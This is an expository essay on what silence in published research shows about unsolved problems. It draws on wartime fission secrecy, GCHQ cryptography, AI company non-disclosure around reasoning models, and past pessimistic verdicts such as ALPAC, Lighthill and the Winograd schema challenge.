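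Researchers publish their successes but not their failures, so silence in the literature is good evidence that nobody has succeeded, but a reader can't tell from it whether twenty groups failed or none tried. To find out, the reader has to look for other evidence of attempts, such as partial results, prizes, or competitions that list all their entrants.

Many open problems have had very little work done on them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that used AI in mathematics, found 717 records of work on named open problems, 36 of which concerned problems first posed in 2026. A problem that is a few months old may be open only because few people have seen it. Older problems can be neglected too. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and forgotten by mathematicians, and that small changes to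 well-known techniques were enough to solve them. These problems had been open for decades without being especially hard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, also distinguishes a problem's obscurity from its difficulty.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to record failures as well as successes. Announcements of AI solutions usually omit how many problems the system tried, so if a problem isn't mentioned, the system may have failed on it or never been given it. For the benchmark, Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance, most of which mathematicians had already studied extensively. Five AI models each tried every problem, with a limit of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

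All five models have now tried and failed to solve each of the remaining problems. But each model made only one attempt per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, so the scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

Even a long record of failure shows only that a problem is hard for the people who have tried it with the methods they used. Mathematicians had written many papers on Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and had obtained only partial results. That was good evidence that the problem was hard for them, but in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the conjecture.

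## What does the open literature miss about work inside AI companies?

The argument from silence works best when people who solve a problem want to publish. Governments and companies sometimes want to keep their results secret, and the open literature can then fall years behind what some people already know.

### Three secrets and how long they lasted

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing on the subject. In the spring of 1939, several American and British physicists agreed to withhold their papers. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published an estimate that each split released between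 three and four neutrons. That paper helped prompt government research in Britain and Germany.

In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began persuading journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who decided which ones could be published. That spring, American physicists had already withheld the findings that carbon could slow the neutrons in a reactor and that a reactor could make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. The US government first described this work openly in August 1945, about five years later.

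The silence misled some who relied on the journals. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might have changed the course of the war.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from the same silence that there was a secret project. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) probably overstates the letter's effect when it says that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of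 Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that a spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 saying that a bomb was feasible. Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

Flyorov's inference was sound because physicists in a busy field had just made a spectacular discovery and then stopped publishing all at once. Researchers who run out of ideas usually keep publishing partial results for years. The silence was evidence only that people were working in secret, not that they had succeeded. Nobody had a bomb in April 1942, and the first reactor didn't run until that December. The censorship wasn't much of a secret, since TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship" and that *The Physical Review* had gone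 from two issues a month to one.

The second case, public-key cryptography, left no such gap in the journals. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages normally had to share a secret key first. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key, which is needed to decrypt it. In RSA, the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and decryption depends on knowing the primes, which are very hard to recover from the product.

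James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related way to agree on a key in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and their own version of Williamson's method in 1976, and RSA followed in 1977. Ellis wrote a history of the work in 1987. The agency expected some academic interest in the history but decided to keep it internal, according to a notice quoted in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997).

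GCHQ began to release the papers on 16 December 1997. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, they show a remarkable parallel with academic research "if authentic and complete". Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe the claims.

The third case is differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers. The attacker has pairs of messages encrypted that differ in a known way. Many ciphers combine the message with the key by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, under which anything combined with itself disappears. For two inputs a and b and a key k,

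(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs at that step without knowing the key. Some differences then lead to particular output differences unusually often, and with enough pairs this reveals the key.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which became an American national standard in 1977, to resist differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM knew of this attack by 1974. After discussions with the US National Security Agency, the design rules were kept secret because they would have revealed the attack. Some of the ideas appeared in open work in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, followed by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir.

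Outsiders knew the design rules were unpublished, and many suspected that the cipher had a hidden weakness. Coppersmith said the rules were withheld because of the cipher's strengths. He had an interest in defending the design, but the cipher itself supports his account. Other researchers worked out several of the rules by studying it, and Biham and Shamir's attack needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages.

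| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Spring 1940 | August 1945 | About 5 years |
| Public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| The RSA method | November 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |

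In the last four rows, the gap ended because outsiders made the same discovery. GCHQ didn't announce its work until 27 years after Ellis's report. These cases are famous because the secrets lasted, so they can't show how often silence hides a success. Companies also have less power than governments to punish people who talk.

### What AI companies hold back

AI companies have published less detail about their work since chatbots became a large business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

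Google DeepMind, which had been known for publishing, also became more restrictive. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Berkowitz's *Shifting tides* reports DeepMind's reply that the rules save researchers from wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

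An embargo mainly limits what a reader can infer about recent work, while a refusal to publish also limits what they can infer about older work. In the earlier example, half of the unpublished successes became public each year. A six-month embargo on all of them would cut the share that is public after one year from 50% to 29%, but the share after three years only from 88% to 82%. If companies instead never publish a third of their successes, the reporting probability can't rise above 67%, however long the reader waits.

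The Financial Times also described ordinary publication bias. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

A 2026 study led by John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford University, measured how little the newer companies publish. It covered 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion and counted papers and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at one of them. More than half of the companies had none, according to Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). Together, the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500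 employees, only eight had published five or more qualifying papers.

The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their research, so it understates what they disclose. It still shows that a reader who searches only journals, conferences and preprint sites will miss a lot. Researchers quoted by Xu say AI companies hold back because they gain little from disclosure, whereas a drug company can patent a finding and then publish it. Google, for example, patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays to use it.

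Companies are quicker to announce impressive results than to explain their methods. In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026) points out in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that Alpöge announced it in a tweet rather than a preprint. The reporting probability is high for a result like this if the reader looks beyond papers, but much lower for the training methods behind the model. Outsiders currently see little of a company's training code, model designs or measurements of how performance changes with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a proposal to let them see everything that the company's researchers can see.

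### How long the method behind reasoning models stayed secret

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Others soon published a method that worked about as well, so OpenAI's method is a good test of how far the open literature lags.

Most of the ingredients were already public. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve more mathematics problems when the examples in the prompt include intermediate steps. Two months later, Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, in which a model writes solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats. In 2023, OpenAI itself published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, on training a second model to check each step of a solution. But no paper had shown that large-scale reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length and correct its own mistakes.

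When OpenAI announced o1, it revealed that reinforcement learning was the main method, and that accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the training problems, or how it rewarded the model. It also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

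The Chinese company DeepSeek put a reasoning model online as a preview on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, without explaining how it worked. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper describing the method. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, mainly for being correct. The training then uses

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

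and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With this method and no worked solutions, DeepSeek raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's full o1.

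The paper also has a section on methods that failed, including a search through possible steps, similar to the search in game-playing programs, and a model that scored each step. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other. OpenAI may have used them even though they failed at DeepSeek, since R1 shows only that one method works.

The R1 paper appeared 130 days after o1-preview, but OpenAI must have had its method before it released the model. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. In July 2024, it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, which was the press's name for o1 before its release. If Q* already used a working version of the method, the open literature lagged by about 14 months. But Q* was reportedly solving only school-level mathematics, and the method may have become useful later,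 so the lag was probably between about four and 14 months.

Somebody probably had such a method by June 2024, although a search of the literature at that time would have found no demonstration of one. A reader could more safely have concluded from that search that nobody had one by the end of 2022.

### Whether secrets leak quickly

Some people argue that no important method stays inside one AI company for long, because researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and because rivals get clues from every new product. The history of reasoning models supports the point about products better than the point about staff. Leaks from OpenAI's staff revealed a project name and some excitement, but not a method others could use. Rivals learned from the announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning worked and was worth a lot of computing.

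Knowing that something is possible can save years. After Stalin made the bomb a priority in 1945, the Soviet project took about four years, roughly as long as the American one, even though the war had devastated the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had help from spies, and they also knew that a bomb would work.

No public account traces R1 to someone who had left OpenAI, but this is only weak evidence against such a leak, since neither the company nor the employee would want to advertise it. DeepSeek also had its own starting point, a formula for comparing answers within a group, which it published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be another kind of leak through a product.

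A four-month lag is probably near the short end of the range for important methods, because OpenAI sold the model, named the main ingredient, and faced rivals who already had the other ingredients. None of this would apply to a method that a company used only internally. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use (Parekh, 2026, *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*). If the companies keep those models internal, rivals will lose their best source of clues, and the lag could grow.

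As in 1939, one group can end the secrecy for everyone by publishing. DeepSeek did this for reasoning models, but it could do so only because it had found a method that worked.

### Evidence from outside the papers

**Released models** are the best evidence, because outsiders can test them. They set a minimum for what a company can do. A released model's failure at a task is weaker evidence about the company's unreleased models, and outsiders can't tell from a success what method produced it. Companies also choose which scores to announce and when, because they want their models to look good. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon with a leading benchmark score before anyone outside the company could use it, which Mowshowitz (2026) complained about in *AI #192*.

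**System cards and model cards** describe a model and its safety tests, and can include weaknesses that an advertisement would omit. But the company writes them, and it has reasons to sound reassuring and to protect its methods. Google had promised to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

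Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to flatter its model, but they depend on the company for access. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. An evaluation that doesn't mention a new method is therefore poor evidence that the company has none.

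**Staff statements** can reveal work long before a paper does, as the reports about Q* did. But some staff have reasons to make large claims. Employees who own shares gain if people believe their company is ahead, and those who want stricter regulation may stress how powerful its models are. Confidentiality agreements also keep staff from giving details that others could check. Axios had more than two dozen sources, so the worry inside the companies is probably real, but this doesn't show what the models can do.

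**Hiring** shows what a company is trying to do, though not whether it will succeed. In July 2023, 14 months before OpenAI released o1-preview, Noam Brown, known for programs that beat professional poker players, joined the company and announced a plan to make the reasoning methods used in such games work more generally. Companies may exaggerate their ambitions to attract recruits, but they rarely hire expensive specialists for work they don't intend to do.

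Staff moves can also explain a silence that looks suspicious. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that Google had in the past year reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If those researchers now publish less about proteins because of the move, a reader who reasoned like Flyorov might wrongly suspect a secret breakthrough.

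**Securities filings** deserve more trust than blog posts on factual claims, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But a filing can overstate both prospects and risks, since the company wants to look successful and its lawyers want to list everything that could go wrong. Mowshowitz found that what Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 filing differed from what it says elsewhere. Anthropic reported in the filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is useful evidence about how Anthropic works, but it doesn't show whether the code contained a new idea.

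**Companies' research reports** are most convincing when they include figures that don't help the company. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI sells such agents and had set itself the goal of building an automated researcher, so it had an interest in showing a rise. It had less reason to publish the agents' 25% success rate at writing code to run its models for users, which makes that figure easier to believe. But success rates don't show what the research found, so readers can't learn from even a candid report whether OpenAI has solved a particular problem.

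## How did earlier verdicts of no progress turn out?

Some verdicts of no progress are old enough to check against what happened next. Each combines a claim that nobody has solved the problem so far with a forecast that nobody will solve it soon. Papers and tests are direct evidence for the claim, but the forecast also depends on the assumption that future attempts will resemble earlier ones in methods, computers and data.

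### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1964, US defence, intelligence and science agencies had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade, mostly from Russian into English. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning a text into a useful translation with no human translating or editing. The committee concluded that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text.

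The committee based this on tests of working systems as well as on what researchers said. In one study, people read Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, or in machine output that a person had corrected. Compared with readers of the human translation, the others did worse on every measure:

| What people read | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output, physics | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
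| Corrected output, physics | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Raw output, earth sciences | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Corrected output, earth sciences | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation was also slower and more expensive than human translation. The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average. A government service that used human translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words and delivered 50 pages in 15 days.

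The committee also printed the output of four systems on a Russian article about space biology. It found these samples less readable than sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only a small set of chosen sentences. The later systems had the much harder task of translating unprepared text, and two of them were still prototypes, so their worse output doesn't mean that the field had gone backwards.

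Hutchins still agrees that the quality was poor and didn't justify the money spent. The verdict on past progress was therefore mostly right, although it depended on a strict definition of "useful". Hutchins (2014) notes that the rough output satisfied many recipients who needed information quickly.

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but admitted that nobody could guarantee this forecast. It quoted Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge. He believed a machine would first have to understand what it was translating.

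Many readers dropped these qualifications. According to Hutchins, the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. A few American projects survived, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975, and work continued in Europe and Japan. Because so few Americans were still trying, the lack of American results in those years was weak evidence that the problem was hard.

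The method that eventually changed the field came from speech recognition. Warren Weaver had suggested translating by statistics in 1949, but researchers soon gave up the idea. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, blamed slow computers and a shortage of machine-readable text for this, more than the theoretical objections of the time. Computers had since become about 100,000 times faster. To translate a French sentence T, their program at IBM looked for the English sentence S with the highest value of

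Pr(S) × Pr(T | S).

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence S, which is higher for word sequences that are common in English. The second is the probability that a translator given S would write the French sentence T. By Bayes' theorem, the English sentence with the highest product is the most probable one given the French.

The IBM team estimated these probabilities from about three million pairs of matching sentences in the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program learned that "hear" often corresponds to "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". The team gave it no dictionary or theory of meaning, and so avoided the obstacle that Yngve described without removing it.

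ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, had come close to identifying what was missing. In a statement printed with the report, he wrote that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers could tackle the real problems only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and collection of text.

By about 2000, developers were building translation systems for email and web pages, as Hutchins describes in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*. Matching professional translators took much longer. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged translations of deliberately difficult texts, and human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machines had passed the human translation in accuracy but not in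 fluency.

ALPAC's forecast held for about 30 years if rough translations count as useful, and for more than 50 if they must match a good human translator's. The committee was right that there was no "immediate" prospect of useful machine translation, but people who thought the problem was hopeless were wrong.

### AI research and the Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics, to review artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill describes his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature and consulting researchers. The Council published it in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with comments by four other scientists.

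Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning practical applications. Category C was the study of the nervous system, including computer models of it. Category B was "building robots", meaning any program or device that served neither purpose. Lighthill considered Category B worthwhile only if it helped the other two, and judged that it had failed.

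One reason was the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by trying sequences of steps, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each added step. With ten options at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 10 billion sequences of ten steps. General methods were therefore too slow for all but small problems. The programs that did better needed detailed knowledge of their subject, which people had to put in. Even with that knowledge, chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur.

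John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, reviewed Lighthill's survey. His main objection was that its three categories left out the field's central aim of understanding how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a machine or an animal. Chess research had made progress of this kind. The first programmers assumed that the most important part of a chess program was its formula for judging positions, and Lighthill made a similar claim. Experiments showed that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more.

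McCarthy also replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Much of their work was on heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of possibilities to search. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for proving theorems, and called the field "only moderately successful" so far. McCarthy also complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked. The two therefore agreed about much of the record and mainly disagreed about what should count as progress.

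Lighthill's forecast was less accurate than his verdict on past progress. According to an encyclopedia article, *Lighthill report*, he expected category B to disappear within 25 years, category A to become ordinary engineering, and category C to merge with psychology and neurobiology. In 1998, researchers were still building the general-purpose robots and programs of category B. A single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

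McCarthy knew the field far better than Lighthill did, but his forecasts about chess failed too. He bet £250 on a stronger chess program by 1978, and lost. In his review, he also predicted that master-level play would take more than better searching, because programs would have to recognise the patterns that people call chess ideas. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. The combinatorial explosion was still there, but special hardware let the program search far enough to win.

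After the report, the British government ended its support for AI research at most universities. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with a national computing programme named after John Alvey.

### A test of common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge as a test of machine understanding, and in 2012 he and two colleagues published a fuller account. A typical question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and asks what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one version right and the other wrong, so such tricks should score 50%. People score about 95%.

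Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the Winograd schema questions seemed far beyond the programs of the time. The first round of the 2016 competition used 60 similar questions, mostly from existing books and articles, and none of the six entries did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original collection to 2018.

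| Date | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 competition questions | 58% |
| 2018 | Original collection | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 from the original collection | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 | 90.1% |

In 2016, someone surveying the field could correctly have said that no program passed the test. A forecast that none would pass for another decade would have been wrong within three years. The programs that passed were language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on questions similar to the test's. Most of the 2016 entrants had worked directly on the supposed obstacle, their programs' lack of knowledge about the world. But they added only the knowledge that the published examples required, and the programs failed on new ones.

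Some of the early failures also came from how the questions were asked. In 2018, the GLUE tests included a version of the pronoun questions that asked whether one sentence followed from another. Programs based on BERT did no better on this version than a program that always gave the most common answer. The questions were much easier when researchers changed them back to the pronoun form, and by June 2019 the best score was 89.0%.

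Levesque's collaborators no longer think passing the test shows common sense. Several people had warned them, including Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines. He predicted in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the three people behind the 2012 account, now say Hofstadter was right. They point out that simple word associations are enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions. For example, people often talk of repairing a roof but rarely of repairing a tree.

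The questions had also leaked into training data. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, cite a finding that one large public collection of training text contained 58.2% of them. They ran their own tests on WinoGrande, a newer and much larger set of similar questions. When they rewrote its sentences so that the missing word came last, every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. They found that memorisation had little effect on WinoGrande scores, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

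But the rewriting also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after each possible answer, while for the rewritten ones they compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. Part of the drop may come from that change rather than from weak reasoning. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, so the result doesn't describe current ones.

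Kocijan and colleagues suggested that better tests might include answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from instructions. Language models now do both routinely, which is much better evidence of common sense than the 2019 score of 90.1% on Winograd schemas. That score was weak evidence that programs had gained an ability people have, although their early failures on the schemas were good evidence that they had lacked it.

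### A negative verdict that has held

Lighthill concluded that general reasoning programs would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities unless people added guidance for each problem, and this part of his argument has held for more than 50 years. Early researchers had hoped to build a program that could solve problems in any subject once people had written down the relevant facts. The best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s. Two of its inventors, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

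McCarthy rejected most of Lighthill's survey but agreed that the inventors of such schemes had been wrong about what the schemes could do. He still thought one would probably work eventually, but none has so far. The knowledge-based programs of 2016 are only weak evidence, because their builders gave them so little knowledge. The systems that succeeded where the older approach had failed are stronger evidence. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, searched through possible moves but had learned from data which ones to consider. Language models learned about the world from text rather than from facts entered by hand.

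The lack of published successes is evidence here that nobody succeeded, because a general reasoner that worked from hand-written facts alone would be major news, and many of the people who tried to build one were academics with strong reasons to publish.

This verdict was also easier to get right because it concerned a particular method. It would have been wrong only if that method had proved sufficient, whereas a forecast that nobody will solve translation is wrong if any method works, including one from another field. A method that isn't enough by itself may still be useful in combination with something new, as search was in AlphaGo.

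### What overturned the other verdicts

| Verdict | Right about the past? | Right about the future? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful machine translation (1966) | Mostly | For about 30 years | A method from speech recognition, more text, faster computers |
| Category B has failed (1973) | Partly | No | Faster computers for chess, learning from data for much else |
| Programs can't pass the Winograd test (2016) | Yes | For about three years | Language models, with training on similar questions |
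| General reasoning from hand-written facts won't be enough (1973) | Yes | Yes, so far | Nothing yet |

In the three cases where the forecast failed, computing power, data and methods from elsewhere contributed more than direct work on the obstacle that experts had named. Surveys of papers on a problem are a poor way to predict such changes, because those papers mostly describe the methods its specialists already use. The same difficulty applies to current claims that AI still needs a breakthrough, to the extent that they are forecasts.

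A few famous cases can't show how often verdicts of no progress turn out to be wrong. People remember ALPAC and Lighthill partly because later events made their pessimism look striking, while few people talk about committees that correctly dismissed ideas that are now forgotten. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to collect all such verdicts from a given period, regardless of how they turned out, and check each one after the same number of years.

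## What can the literature say about breakthroughs that are still needed?

Sceptics about current AI often name a breakthrough they think the field still needs, such as continual learning. This claim has three premises: the breakthrough is necessary for some goal, nobody has achieved it, and nobody is close. Papers are good evidence on the second premise, weaker evidence on the third, and almost no evidence on the first.

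### Necessary, missing and distant

The second premise is an ordinary claim that a problem is unsolved, so the argument from silence applies, and a careful search that finds no solution can be strong evidence for it.

The first premise is about every possible system, including those nobody has built. A hundred programs that lack continual learning and fail at office work also lack many other things, any of which could be why they fail. Sometimes a proof can show that something more is necessary, as when it shows that a linear classifier can't follow a curved boundary. Nobody has a comparable proof for human-level AI, partly because nobody has defined the goal precisely enough. Experts have also been wrong about what was necessary, as Yngve was about translation and McCarthy was about chess.

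To assess the third premise, a reader can look at partial results and at how hard the tasks in recent papers are. But if a solution comes from a method that the specialists aren't using, as happened with the Winograd questions, their papers will contain little sign of it beforehand.

The claim requires all three premises to be true, which limits how much a search of the literature can raise its probability. Suppose a reader gives the first premise a probability of 0.7, the second 0.7 if the first is true, and the third 0.6 if the first two are true. The claim then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29. If a long search raises the second figure to 0.95, the claim's probability rises to about 0.40. Even certainty that nobody has achieved the breakthrough would raise it only to 0.42.

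### How many ideas are missing

One sceptical argument is that six problems remain unsolved: planning tasks that have subtasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations, and reliability. On this view, language models have made no progress on any of them, and human-level AI is very unlikely within five to ten years.

Two of the six problems, reliability and coping with the unfamiliar, come in degrees, so a single advance that holds up in a fair comparison would refute the claim of "no progress" on either. Some of the evidence is also old. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from 971,000 human games, which would take more than 18 years to play at ten minutes each. This is good evidence about the methods of 2019, but not necessarily about current ones.

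Long lists also encourage pessimism because multiplying the chances of solving each problem gives a small number. If each of the six problems has a 50% chance of being solved within ten years, and the chances are independent, the chance of solving all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If only three are necessary, the chance of solving those three is 12.5%. The chances probably aren't independent either, since one method may solve several problems, as language models did with translation, programming and the Winograd questions.

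Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated the subject with Abram Demski in 2025, thinks that a strong mind requires several ideas about how minds work, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have discovered few of them. This argument doesn't rely on a list of the missing ideas. Since nobody knows how many are missing or how long each will take to find, Benson-Tilsen spreads the likely dates for building such a mind over a long period.

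Part of this argument resembles the file-drawer problem. Language models learn mostly from finished work, and mathematicians rarely write down the false starts and discarded ideas that led to a proof. Benson-Tilsen therefore argues that the models learn from the results of discovery but not from the process. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly addresses this, because the model also learns from its own attempts.

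Benson-Tilsen also rejects the optimistic argument that AI "just needs" one more thing, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. Seeing no other obstacle doesn't mean that researchers know how to build AI, just as seeing no reason for a bridge to fall doesn't mean that someone knows how to build it. Researchers may also achieve a weak version of the missing thing and mistake it for the full one. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but a child's play is much richer than that. Similarly, a paper with "continual learning" in its title may report something far weaker than what sceptics say AI lacks.

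Demski thinks companies can deal with the obstacles one at a time. Someone at the debate compared this to whack-a-mole and objected that unforeseen obstacles would keep appearing. Demski replied that companies can try again after failing, so they don't need a theory that predicts every obstacle, and that once AI is good enough at research, it can help remove the obstacles that remain. Demski pointed out that the companies had already changed their methods twice, by training on human ratings for ChatGPT in 2022 and by using reinforcement learning for reasoning models in 2024.

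Benson-Tilsen answered that having ten times as much spare time wouldn't make people produce the missing ideas ten times faster, and that the companies aren't working on those ideas anyway. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2030 at less than 4%, and understood Demski's overall estimate for that date to be 60%. The two agreed about the weaknesses of the models of 2025, including poor performance on new and creative tasks, but disagreed about whether those weaknesses were fundamental and how quickly companies could fix them, which are questions about the first and third premises.

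Other people accept that AI may need a new method but expect researchers to find it quickly. Companies have had little reason to look for one while larger versions of their current methods keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they could all turn their researchers and computers to the search at once. If they've barely looked so far, a shortage of papers on alternatives would be weak evidence that a new method is hard to find.

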